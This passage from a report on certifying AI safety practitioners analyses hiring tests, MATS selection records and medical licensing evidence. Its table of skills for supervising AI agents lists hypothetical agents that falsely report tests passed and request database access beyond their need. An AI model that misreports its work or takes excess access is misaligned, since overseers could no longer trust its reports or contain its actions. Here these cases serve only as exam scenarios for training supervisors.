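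Both exams probably give an employer better evidence of practical skill than a multiple-choice test does. But GIAC's statement that its practical sections ensure that holders "can do the job" goes further than its published evidence supports. GIAC's *Why a Job Task Analysis Is the Foundation of Every Great Certification* describes job task analysis surveys, which support the choice of exam content. Neither GIAC nor OffSec reports, in its public descriptions of these exams, how people who passed later performed at work.

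### When candidates can use AI

Language models now pass many professional exams, including the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam that most US states use. Anyone taking an unsupervised written test could therefore use one to pass without knowing the subject. Practical tasks are now only slightly harder to fake this way.

Anthropic had this problem with a hiring test for engineers who make its software run faster. Tristan Hume, who wrote the test, describes the problem in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Candidates had four hours at home to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, and could use AI as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

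The test seemed to work well at first. One person in the first batch scored far above the rest, joined the company and soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic might have overlooked them if it had judged them by their CVs alone. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show how low scorers would have done, since Anthropic presumably didn't hire them.

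In May 2025 a new model, Claude Opus 4, beat almost all the human candidates within the time limit. Hume rewrote the test to begin where the model started to struggle, and cut the time to two hours. A few months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score anyone had achieved in two hours. The person who achieved that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the two-hour test, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would in the job. Others proposed hiring only people who could do much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half the test understanding the problem, so someone trying to direct Claude would always be behind, and the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

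Hume eventually replaced the test with puzzles in a small, unusual programming language that models had seen little of in training. Early scores correlated with the quality of candidates' past work, although Hume gives no figure. The new test is much less like the job, and Hume concedes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Stronger models have come out since, so this test may also need replacing.

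This is a serious problem for scenario tasks in general. Their main advantage is that they resemble the job, but the more common the job, the more examples of it are in a model's training data. Puzzles that models can't solve are an alternative, but they may measure a talent the job doesn't require.

Examiners of AI safety practitioners may be in a better position than Hume, because much of the job is checking what AI has produced. They could give candidates an AI-written evaluation report with known faults and ask them to find the faults using any tool. If a model can find all the faults unaided, the employer may not need a person for that task. If it can't, examiners can see what the candidate adds.

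#### Finished work and the thinking behind it

Reports and risk assessments are a weaker guide to competence when candidates can write them with AI. Siddique compares two engineers who each produce a table of the ways a product could fail. One thinks through the failures and uses AI to format the table, while the other accepts a list that AI generated. The tables could be identical, but only the first engineer has shown any ability to find hazards.

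The second engineer may also miss hazards they would have found alone. Siddique calls this the competence shadow. People who start from an AI's list tend to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see how quickly the list appeared may allow less time for the review.

In Siddique's illustrative model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who starts from the AI's list finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, so together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 68%. If the engineer works alone first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find about 90%. Siddique chose the inputs, and nobody has measured them in real safety work, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would shrink as AI got better at finding hazards.

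An examiner could have candidates analyse a system without AI and submit the result, then revise it with AI and submit it again. The first submission would show what they can find themselves, and the second whether they can use AI without accepting its mistakes. The first part would need supervision. Where that isn't possible, the examiner could briefly interview candidates about why they included one hazard and dismissed another, which would make it harder to pass off an AI's reasoning as their own.

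### The missing test for supervising AI agents

Practitioners increasingly have to supervise AI agents that can change files, run code and spend money. Verí breaks competent supervision down into seven skills, but the validated tests in his review cover only parts of it. The table pairs each skill with a task that an examiner could plausibly set.

| Skill | Possible task |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it needs | The agent requests access to a whole database to read one table |
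| Notice when new evidence undermines an approved plan | Halfway through, a test reveals that a key assumption was false |
| Keep a working version, and decide whether to continue, narrow the task, go back, restart or ask for help | The agent keeps patching a project that it has broken |
| Keep the reviewer independent of whoever did the work | The candidate chooses what to show a second agent that will review the first one's code |
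| Keep agents that work in parallel from interfering with each other | Two agents need to edit the same file |
| Check independently that the work is finished | The agent reports that all tests passed, but the log shows that it never ran them |
| Report which checks failed, were skipped or remain unverified | The candidate writes a handover note after a partly successful job |

A marker who looked only at the final product could miss most of these failures. An agent might produce working code after the supervisor gave it access to confidential data that it didn't need. Verí therefore suggests recording what candidates do in an isolated test environment, including the permissions they grant, the checks they run and when they go back to an earlier version.

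Using real AI agents in a scenario test would make it less fair, because the same agent can behave well with one candidate and badly with the next. The examiner could instead use a scripted agent that makes the same mistakes for everyone. Candidates might then learn the script from each other, so the examiner would need several versions of similar difficulty.

Verí's list is a proposal, and he may have missed some tests because he extended an earlier review instead of doing a new search of every database. Nobody has shown that people who are good at one of the seven skills tend to be good at the others, so someone who is strict about permissions may still be careless about evidence. If so, a single "agent supervision" score would be misleading, and examiners should report each skill separately.

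Verí also proposes comparing test results with samples of people's work taken 30 and 60 days later. If the test works, people who did well on it should allow fewer unauthorised actions, make fewer unsupported claims and have to redo less of their work.

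## Admission scores followed into a research fellowship

The MATS research fellowship already has records for a study much like the one Verí proposes. It tests applicants, admits a few, and later asks mentors to rate the fellows. Comparing the test scores with the ratings is the closest anyone has come to measuring predictive validity among AI safety researchers, although most fellows are new to the field and none of the tests leads to a credential.

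The comparison appears in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. Their origin is uncertain because they are unsigned and hosted on a public website outside MATS's own domain, and MATS doesn't seem to have published a version. They include recommendations for MATS's next admissions round, so they probably began as an internal document. The notes mention a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that an AI system did much of the work. The analyses use anonymised records, including the alumni survey discussed earlier. The written summaries sometimes disagree with the tables beside them, in which case the tables are safer to rely on.

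### How MATS chose its fellows

For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and language models graded the rest against rubrics. Applicants with high enough grades chose which mentors to apply to. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and applicants near the top of those lists got offers.

On the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI systems, the grades went into a single score out of 4:

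composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical grade is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research grade falls by 15% if the applicant's experience is only adjacent to the research they want to do, and by 40% if it is distant. For example, an applicant who gets 3 for research, 4 for machine learning, 2 for software, 3 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills has a technical grade of 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2. Their composite is 1.50 + 1.12 + 0.30 = 2.92 with directly relevant experience and about 2.70 with adjacent experience. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose these weights by judgement and didn't fit them to data.

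The composite agreed fairly well with mentors' choices. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of .68 for whether at least one mentor ranked an applicant, among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors. The AUC is .82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants, but this is a less fair measure of agreement because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the mentors, and mentors couldn't rank anyone else. Only 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth reached them, compared with nearly everyone in the highest fifth.

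The text and table on this page also conflict. According to the text, mentors ranked roughly 60–70% of the top tenth of applicants. The table has only 97 ranked applicants in the whole top fifth, so mentors could have ranked at most 58% of the top tenth.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) all took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether MATS admitted them and with their mentors' average rating on four qualities: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment", or commitment to the programme's aims.

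| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | .71 (.63 to .78) | 57 | -.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | .70 (.63 to .76) | 70 | -.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | .78 (.74 to .82) | 71 | +.02 |

Applicants with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to get in. Among participants, these scores were almost unrelated to mentor ratings. Pooling the three cohorts with the same weighted average that Verí used gives a correlation of about -.09, with a 95% confidence interval from -.23 to .05.

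The AUC for admission may mostly show that reviewers used the coding scores, which they probably saw. Anyone flagged for cheating also got a score of zero, and reviewers presumably rejected most of those people, which would raise the AUC a little.

Mentors rated 275 fellows in these cohorts, but only 198 of them have a coding score in the analysis. Including the other 28% might have changed the result if, for example, MATS let some outstanding researchers skip the test.

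The author calls the finding robust and recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. But MATS chose the fellows partly for their scores, so they aren't a fair sample of the applicants, and the recommendation doesn't follow from the finding.

### What selection does to a correlation

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so range restriction could have weakened these correlations. The effect has a standard formula:

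correlation among those admitted = R × u ÷ √(1 + R² × (u² − 1))

R is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of test scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated u for different kinds of selection. If a programme admits the top 10% of applicants by test score alone, u is .41. A correlation of .40 among applicants would then shrink to .18 among those admitted.

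MATS also considered other things, so admission narrowed the range of coding scores less than selecting on the test alone would have. It admitted between 8% and 13% of the applicants with coding scores. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of .70 to .78 imply that the test correlated about .4 to .5 with whatever decided admission. When a programme admits 10% of applicants on a basis that correlates .5 with the test, the standard deviation of fellows' scores is .89 times that of applicants' scores (u = .89). Fellows' coding scores were therefore probably almost as spread out as applicants' scores. Narrowing of this size would reduce a correlation of .40 to about .36, so it can't explain a result near zero.

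Selection can also distort a correlation in a way this formula leaves out. MATS admits people for several strengths, so an admitted person who is weak in one has to be strong in another. In a hypothetical group of 25 applicants, each is scored from 1 to 5 on coding and on research judgement, with one applicant for each possible pair of scores, so the two skills are unrelated. The quality of a person's work is their coding score plus twice their judgement score. The programme admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 8.

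| Coding | Judgement | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Among these six people, the average quality of work is 13 whether the coding score is 3, 4 or 5, so the correlation between coding and quality is zero. Among all 25 applicants, however, each extra point for coding adds a point of quality, and the correlation is .45. Coding looks useless in the admitted group because the only person who got in with a 3 for coding has perfect judgement. Coding and judgement have a correlation of -.5 in that group, although they are unrelated among all applicants.

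Something similar may have happened at MATS. Fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts (ρ = -.29, -.33 and -.14). The pooled correlation is about -.25, with an interval from -.38 to -.11. MATS may admit excellent programmers who have only a modest interest in AI safety but require a strong commitment from weaker ones. Better programmers may also be less committed in the whole applicant pool, and the fellows' ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Mission alignment shows the strongest pattern of the four qualities, so chance may have exaggerated it.

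A fuller formula covers both effects of selection. Call the test T, the basis for admission A and the later work W:

correlation of T and W among those admitted = (R<sub>TW</sub> − k × R<sub>TA</sub> × R<sub>AW</sub>) ÷ √((1 − k × R<sub>TA</sub>²) × (1 − k × R<sub>AW</sub>²))

Each R is a correlation among all applicants, A is the basis for admission, and k is the share of the variation in A that selection removes, about .83 if 10% get in. Suppose the coding test correlates .45 with A, and A correlates .5 with mentors' ratings. If the test also correlates .20 with those ratings among all applicants, it would correlate only about .02 with them among fellows.

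The observed correlation of -.09 would correspond to about .11 among all applicants, with a confidence interval from 0 to .23. This assumes that the basis for admission correlated .5 with mentors' ratings, which gives MATS's selectors fairly generous credit for predicting them. If that correlation were only .3, the estimate for the coding test would fall to about .03. The test probably predicts mentors' ratings weakly at best, but the records don't show that it is useless.

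### How far to trust mentors' ratings

The coding test could also be better than it looks if mentors' ratings are a poor measure of research ability. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort, which implies an average correlation of about .5 between any two of them. A fellow with high marks for domain skill usually got high marks for mission alignment too, though the two qualities seem quite different.

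The author calls this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every mark. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow might rate their research execution generously, and a good test of research skill would then fail to predict the rating. The pattern could also arise without bias, because fellows who care more about AI safety may work harder, learn more and do better research. MATS could investigate by asking a second person to judge each fellow's research from the written results alone, without knowing the mentor's opinion.

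The ratings are also close together. In *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average is between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, and the middle half of fellows spans 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the cohort. A mentor who rates half a point more generously than another could easily move a fellow past a quarter of the cohort.

Mentors may also judge fellows against their current cohort. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment on behalf of MATS, reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 and that mentor ratings have consistently increased. However, the averages in the tables for four successive cohorts are 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52, so ratings fell in the third. If fellows did improve, mentors' expectations probably rose too, which would make ratings of little use for comparing people across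 years, as a certifying body would need to do.

Supervisors' ratings are a weak measure of performance in ordinary jobs too. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an average reliability of .61 for measures of overall job performance among non-managers, and .46 among managers. If mentors' ratings had a reliability of .61, even a perfect test could correlate only √.61, or .78, with them, and a true correlation of .30 would appear as .23. Unreliable ratings could therefore make a test look less predictive than it is, but they can't explain the slightly negative pooled correlation.

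MATS also measures fellows' work by having reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of .23, .11 and .06 between these grades and mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published a paper (.08, -.03 and .04).

Writing a good plan and carrying one out are different skills, so some disagreement between the two measures is expected. But agreement is so low that a test could look useful when judged by one measure and worthless when judged by the other. Anyone validating an exam for safety researchers would have to decide which measure matters before looking at the results.

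### Predictions from the whole application

A combination of evidence might predict ratings better than one test. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the author combined the coding score with people's education and the skills on their résumés. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence were also available. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which is equivalent to correlations of .28, .58 and .51. (The text claims less than 25% in every cohort.)

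These figures are too high because the author fitted each formula to the same fellows it was supposed to predict. Even useless features would appear to explain some of the variation by chance. The formula for cohort 7.0 used five features and data on 57 fellows. Five sets of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation on average, slightly more than the real features did. With nine features, random numbers would explain about 14% in cohort 8.0 and 17% in cohort 9.0. The standard adjustment for this problem reduces the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

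The reviewers' judgement seems to be the useful part of the admission scores. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares it with counts of the skills that a language model found in each résumé, sorted by level of expertise. Four scores from the central reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in two cohorts. The counts explained 5% and 6%, about as much as random numbers would. The counts are much cruder than the full composite MATS used in 2026, so this doesn't show that people are better than AI at judging applicants. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings to compare with that composite when the author ran the analysis.

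*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9.0, mentors rated the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation 0.33 points higher on average than the other 54. But knowing about the reference didn't improve the prediction of mentors' ratings once the formula included reviewers' scores. A certificate could be redundant in the same way. Even if certified people do better work, the certificate only helps an employer who couldn't have learned the same thing from the rest of the application.

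#### Other outcomes

In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application features also appear to predict who later publishes, with AUCs from .72 to .78. Most of these samples are even smaller, though. In cohort 7.0, 18 of 26 fellows had published, and by a rough calculation, five features with no predictive value would reach an AUC of about .75 in a group like that by chance.

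The author also looked at 87 applicants who took a five-hour take-home research engineering test for a group that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly within MATS. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, their take-home scores correlated .05 with the composite and .15 with the coding test, and both confidence intervals include zero. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, which probably weakened the correlations, and AI help could have made the take-home scores less informative.

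Brass and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in admissions to American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. No measure in the applications predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did later. Those students had also passed a demanding selection, so this result shares some of the weaknesses of the MATS result.

### Ranking AI risks in the approved order

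In the part of the 2026 application most specific to AI safety, applicants ranked AI risks. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports the share of applicants whom at least one mentor wanted.

| Applicants by score on the risk question | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 3.8% |
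| Second fifth | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth of admission scores were four times as likely as those in the lowest to get a place on a mentor's list. The AUC is .65 overall and .61 among empirical applicants who reached the mentors. This drop is fairly small, though the paper describes it as a substantial weakening.

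The result shows that scores on the question agree with the selectors' judgments, but not that the question measures skill. Someone who has read the same essays as the mentors could reproduce the reference order without being able to run an experiment. A capable researcher who disagreed with the order for good reasons would lose marks. The question could still be useful if people who think carefully about risk choose better projects, but testing that would require ratings of fellows' work.

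Other evidence of involvement in AI safety predicted mentors' choices less well. Applicants ticked the kinds of experience they had, such as courses, research programmes and work at safety organisations, and the number they ticked had an AUC of .53, barely better than chance. Time spent in the field was a slightly better predictor, with an AUC of .60. An employer who counts the safety courses on a CV is using a similar measure, and these mentors, at least, barely favoured applicants with more to list.

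A scenario task matched mentors' preferences more closely. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants judged an imaginary research project. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. Another 24 applicants, whom MATS flagged for misusing AI, scored almost the same on average as the top group, but mentors ranked only 12% of them.

### Which hiring methods work in other jobs

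Employers in other occupations have collected much more evidence on which selection methods predict performance. For decades, many relied on a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues revised its estimates in 2022, and the table compares some of these estimates. All are correlations with overall job performance, corrected for errors in measuring that performance.

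| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | -.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | -.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against a set standard. The last column shows the value that about nine in ten settings should exceed. For structured interviews the range is wide, from .18 to .66, so an employer who copies the format without writing good questions could get much less than .42.

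The estimates are fairly good news for written certification exams. Job knowledge tests predicted performance at least as well as work samples (.40 against .33), although work samples look more like the job. The gap is small compared with the variation between settings, so it doesn't show that knowledge tests are better. The estimate for knowledge tests also comes from a 1993 review of people already in their jobs, and those tests covered a specific job. An exam for "AI security" in general might predict less well.

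Years of experience predicted almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt that ISC2's four-year requirement will identify better practitioners. The requirement could still exclude complete beginners, whom most of these studies wouldn't have included.

#### The dispute over the lower estimates

Much of the fall comes from a change in how reviewers correct for range restriction. Earlier reviewers measured the narrowing of scores in a few studies where employers had tested applicants, then applied the same upward correction to every study. But in about 80% of studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually hired on some other basis. Narrowing in those studies is normally slight, for the same reason that it was probably slight for MATS's coding test. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they lacked a sound estimate of the narrowing.

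Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that the range of scores can narrow considerably among existing employees too. If employees' scores on a cognitive ability test were only 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, the estimate of .31 would rise to about .42. Sackett and colleagues agree that such narrowing can happen when an employer hires 10% of applicants or fewer on a basis that correlates above .7 with the test. They think such cases are rare, and argue in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that leaving out the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate.

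Other critics disagree about the direction of the error. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, say that the case for lower estimates is mainly conceptual and needs empirical evidence. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend cognitive ability tests. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the move away from inflated figures but considers any use of corrected correlations for selection dubious.

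The dispute matters most for cognitive ability tests. Sackett and colleagues' 2023 article cites a newer review of studies from this century that puts the correlation at .23 even after correction. The critics are right that nobody knows how much narrowing there was in most of the older studies. But an employer choosing between methods doesn't need to settle this, because structured interviews and job knowledge tests have high estimated correlations in both the old and the new figures.

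#### The coding test by comparison

The coding test at MATS predicted performance less well than a typical work sample does. Before any correction, work samples correlate .26 with performance on average, almost entirely in studies of existing employees. The pooled correlation for MATS fellows, also uncorrected, is -.09, and the upper end of its interval is .05. Selection may partly explain the difference, because MATS admits a much smaller share of applicants than most employers do and probably used the scores to choose them. The test may also cover the wrong part of the job, since a fellow who writes code quickly can still choose a bad research question, and AI agents now write much of the code.

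Combining methods should help predict performance. Sackett and colleagues found that combinations of up to five common methods correlate with performance at .47 on average under their lower estimates, compared with .51 under the older ones. The MATS records loosely fit this, since several reviewers' scores predicted ratings better than the coding test did.

MATS still uses several kinds of assessment. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advanced far enough on the empirical track took a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. It also assessed their research taste before mentors reviewed them. The coding assessment may differ from the one in the older records, so the earlier result might not apply to it.

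MATS could check this by having everyone on the track take the assessment but hiding the scores from reviewers and mentors until it had made its offers. Fellows would then include more people with middling coding scores, and MATS wouldn't have to admit anyone its mentors didn't want. Admitting people for other strengths could still distort the correlation, but MATS would no longer be selecting on the scores themselves.

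## What older professions learned from licensing exams

MATS compared its tests with ratings by mentors who had worked with the fellows for a few months. Medical researchers have gone further and linked doctors' exam scores to complaints and patient deaths, sometimes many years after the exam. Medicine differs a lot from AI safety, but these results show what an exam can predict when researchers have good records.

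### Communication scores and complaints

The Medical Council of Canada introduced a clinical skills exam for new doctors in 1993 and discontinued it in 2021. In the mid-1990s the exam had about 20 short cases, many of them consultations with people trained to play patients. Examiners watched and marked a checklist. In three or four cases they also scored how the candidate communicated, for example with a patient who refused treatment for a terminal illness.

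In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Regulators there investigate every written complaint. By March 2005 the doctors had practised for 2 to 12 years (6.5 on average), and the regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them.

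| Communication score | Upheld complaints per 100 doctors per year |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 4.26 |
| Second quarter | 2.92 |
| Third quarter | 2.68 |
| Highest quarter | 2.51 |

After adjustment for the doctors' sex, specialty, province and foreign training, the lowest quarter's rate was 1.52 times the highest quarter's (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.78). Most of the gap is between the lowest quarter and everyone else, although a statistical test found no clear threshold. An exam body that aims to exclude weak candidates would hope to see this pattern.

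The score is much less informative about any one doctor. At these rates, a doctor in the lowest quarter would get an upheld complaint about once in 23 years, and one in the highest quarter about once in 40. Specialty mattered more than communication, since surgeons' adjusted complaint rate was 2.43 times that of doctors in medical specialties.

The same doctors had taken a written exam with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems. The problems covered only decisions in which a mistake could harm the patient. A score two standard deviations lower on these problems went with 51% more upheld complaints, compared with 38% for the communication score and 25% for multiple choice. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. But the clinical problems predicted complaints at least as well as the multiple-choice questions, despite being much less reliable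 (a Cronbach's alpha of .64 against .91).

The clinical skills exam also scored how well candidates gathered information and solved problems. Neither score predicted complaints, so realistic cases alone did not make a score predictive. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest basing test material on the points where doctors tend to make errors. Verí similarly advises using critical incidents to build scenarios for supervising AI agents.

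Range restriction was probably mild in this study, because the doctors followed included 230 who had failed at the first attempt. Of those, 52 never passed but got a licence anyway while the rules were changing. Researchers rarely get to observe such doctors, because an exam would normally exclude them. But the researchers couldn't match 8.6% of exam takers to any register, and those people had lower scores. The researchers also didn't know how many patients each doctor saw, and a busier doctor has more chances to attract a complaint.

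Complaints against doctors partly reflect whether patients liked them. Sanctions are a more serious outcome, and *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links them to poor results in British exams for general practitioners and hospital physicians.

### Licensing scores and patient deaths

The best-known attempt to link licensing exam scores to patient deaths is a 2014 study by John Norcini and colleagues, *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*. It looked at doctors who had trained abroad and then taken a part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). About a decade after the exam, patients of the lower-scoring doctors were more likely to die.

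A later study by Norcini's team covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic lung disease. Patients whose doctors had average USMLE scores one standard deviation higher had 5.5% lower odds of dying in hospital.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed these records with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their analysis covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They adjusted for the patient's age, race, condition and other illnesses, the doctor's sex and country of training, and the number of patients each doctor and hospital treated. The result was almost the same, with each standard deviation increase in exam score associated with 6% lower odds of death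 (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 27 in every 1,000 patients died, and 6% lower odds would reduce that to roughly 25.

Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Even a perfect exam could therefore have explained only a small part of that variation.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a post on a medical education blog, criticizes the Pennsylvania study by Norcini's team. The researchers had ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they don't have the scores. The more basic objection is that the study credits each patient's outcome to one doctor, when specialists, nurses and colleagues on call also treat the patient. High scorers also get better training posts, so differences in their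 patients' outcomes may come from that training rather than from what the exam measures.

These are good objections, and the 2025 reanalysis doesn't fully answer them, because researchers at the same board ran it on the same records. But it does reduce the chance that the result came from ignoring how patients cluster in hospitals.

Better evidence comes from the American Board of Internal Medicine's (ABIM's) certification exam. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared the exam scores of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who are doctors that mainly treat patients in hospital, with the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days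 than patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%), or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so better hospitals hiring better scorers can't explain the difference. Better training could still explain part of it, and Gray works for ABIM.

### Supervisors' ratings as a rival measure

Gray and colleagues also had the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training. Patients of highly rated doctors died about as often as patients of doctors with low ratings. The estimated death rate was 2.7% higher for patients of the highly rated doctors, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher.

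This complicates the evidence from MATS, where a coding test failed to predict mentors' ratings. If supervisors' ratings miss part of what makes work good, a test can fail to predict them and still be informative about the quality of the work.

Studies of trainee doctors often find the same gap between exams and ratings. Lee, Phan and Desai (2022), in *Evaluation of house staff candidates for program fit*, followed 89 trainees at one American hospital programme as a committee of 12 senior doctors rated them. After six months, trainees who scored one standard deviation higher on the first part of the USMLE were rated 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. By the end of the first year the difference was 0.28 and no longer statistically significant, and by the middle of the third year it was -0.04. Scores on the second part didn't significantly predict ratings at any point.

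The programme had shortlisted applicants partly on academic results and then admitted 89 of the 727 it interviewed, so the range of scores may have been too narrow to show the exams' full value. However, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found the same pattern in family medicine, where licensing scores predicted later exam results but not supervisors' ratings.

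Lee and colleagues also found that the 45 trainees the programme picked using an interview scoring guide later got higher ratings than the 44 admitted the year before. The guide described good and poor answers and measured how well applicants fitted the programme's values. This is encouraging for structured interviews, but the programme was rating people it had chosen for sharing its values, and the two groups trained in different years.

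Supervisors notice some things that matter to patients. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 doctors and found that those whose supervisors had rated them below target in professionalism and communication received more complaints in their first year of practice. Evidence on clinical results is mixed. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* found that ratings of new vascular surgeons correlated with their patients' results after a common operation, but a similar study of general surgeons found no link with complications.

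One plausible reading is that supervisors can see how a trainee treats people but often can't see whether a decision was right. Similarly, an AI evaluator's manager knows whether reports arrive on time and read clearly, but not which planted or accidental flaws the evaluator missed, and a test could measure that.

### Testing doctors again

Until 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certified doctors for life. It then introduced renewal every ten years, and since 2022 doctors have been able to choose a continuous assessment instead. Doctors who choose it answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter, see immediately whether they were right, and pass or fail after five years. In 2026, 85% of those due for assessment chose it over the ten-year exam, according to ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes…* (2026).

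Doctors who score higher on the new assessment also tend to give better care. ABIM (2025) announced a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which patients of the top-scoring quarter had an 8% lower death rate within seven days than patients of the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a similar finding for patients of 7,089 general internists. Of those with a top-quarter doctor, 28.6% received at least one test or treatment of little value, compared with 31.0% of those with a bottom-quarter doctor.

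However, the deaths in ABIM's study happened in the two years before the doctors took the assessment. The study is therefore evidence that the questions identify better doctors, but not that answering them makes doctors better.

Internists whom ABIM certified in 1989 kept their certificates for life, but after a rule change, those certified in 1991 had to renew in 2001. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compares 974 doctors who were exempt from renewal with 956 who weren't. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount among both groups' patients, with a difference of 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients a year (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.9). Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to renew, a difference of about 2.5% of the average cost.

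Other studies disagree about whether renewing certification is associated with better outcomes. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a commentary, cites an analysis of 33 studies. Of these, 16 found better outcomes with renewal, 14 found no association and three found worse outcomes. Most of the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions.

An employer choosing between two AI safety evaluators can reasonably use a recent test score even if taking the test doesn't make anyone better at the job. But a government deciding whether to require every practitioner to retake an exam needs evidence that the requirement changes their work, and in medicine that evidence is limited.

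### Why reactor operators keep requalifying

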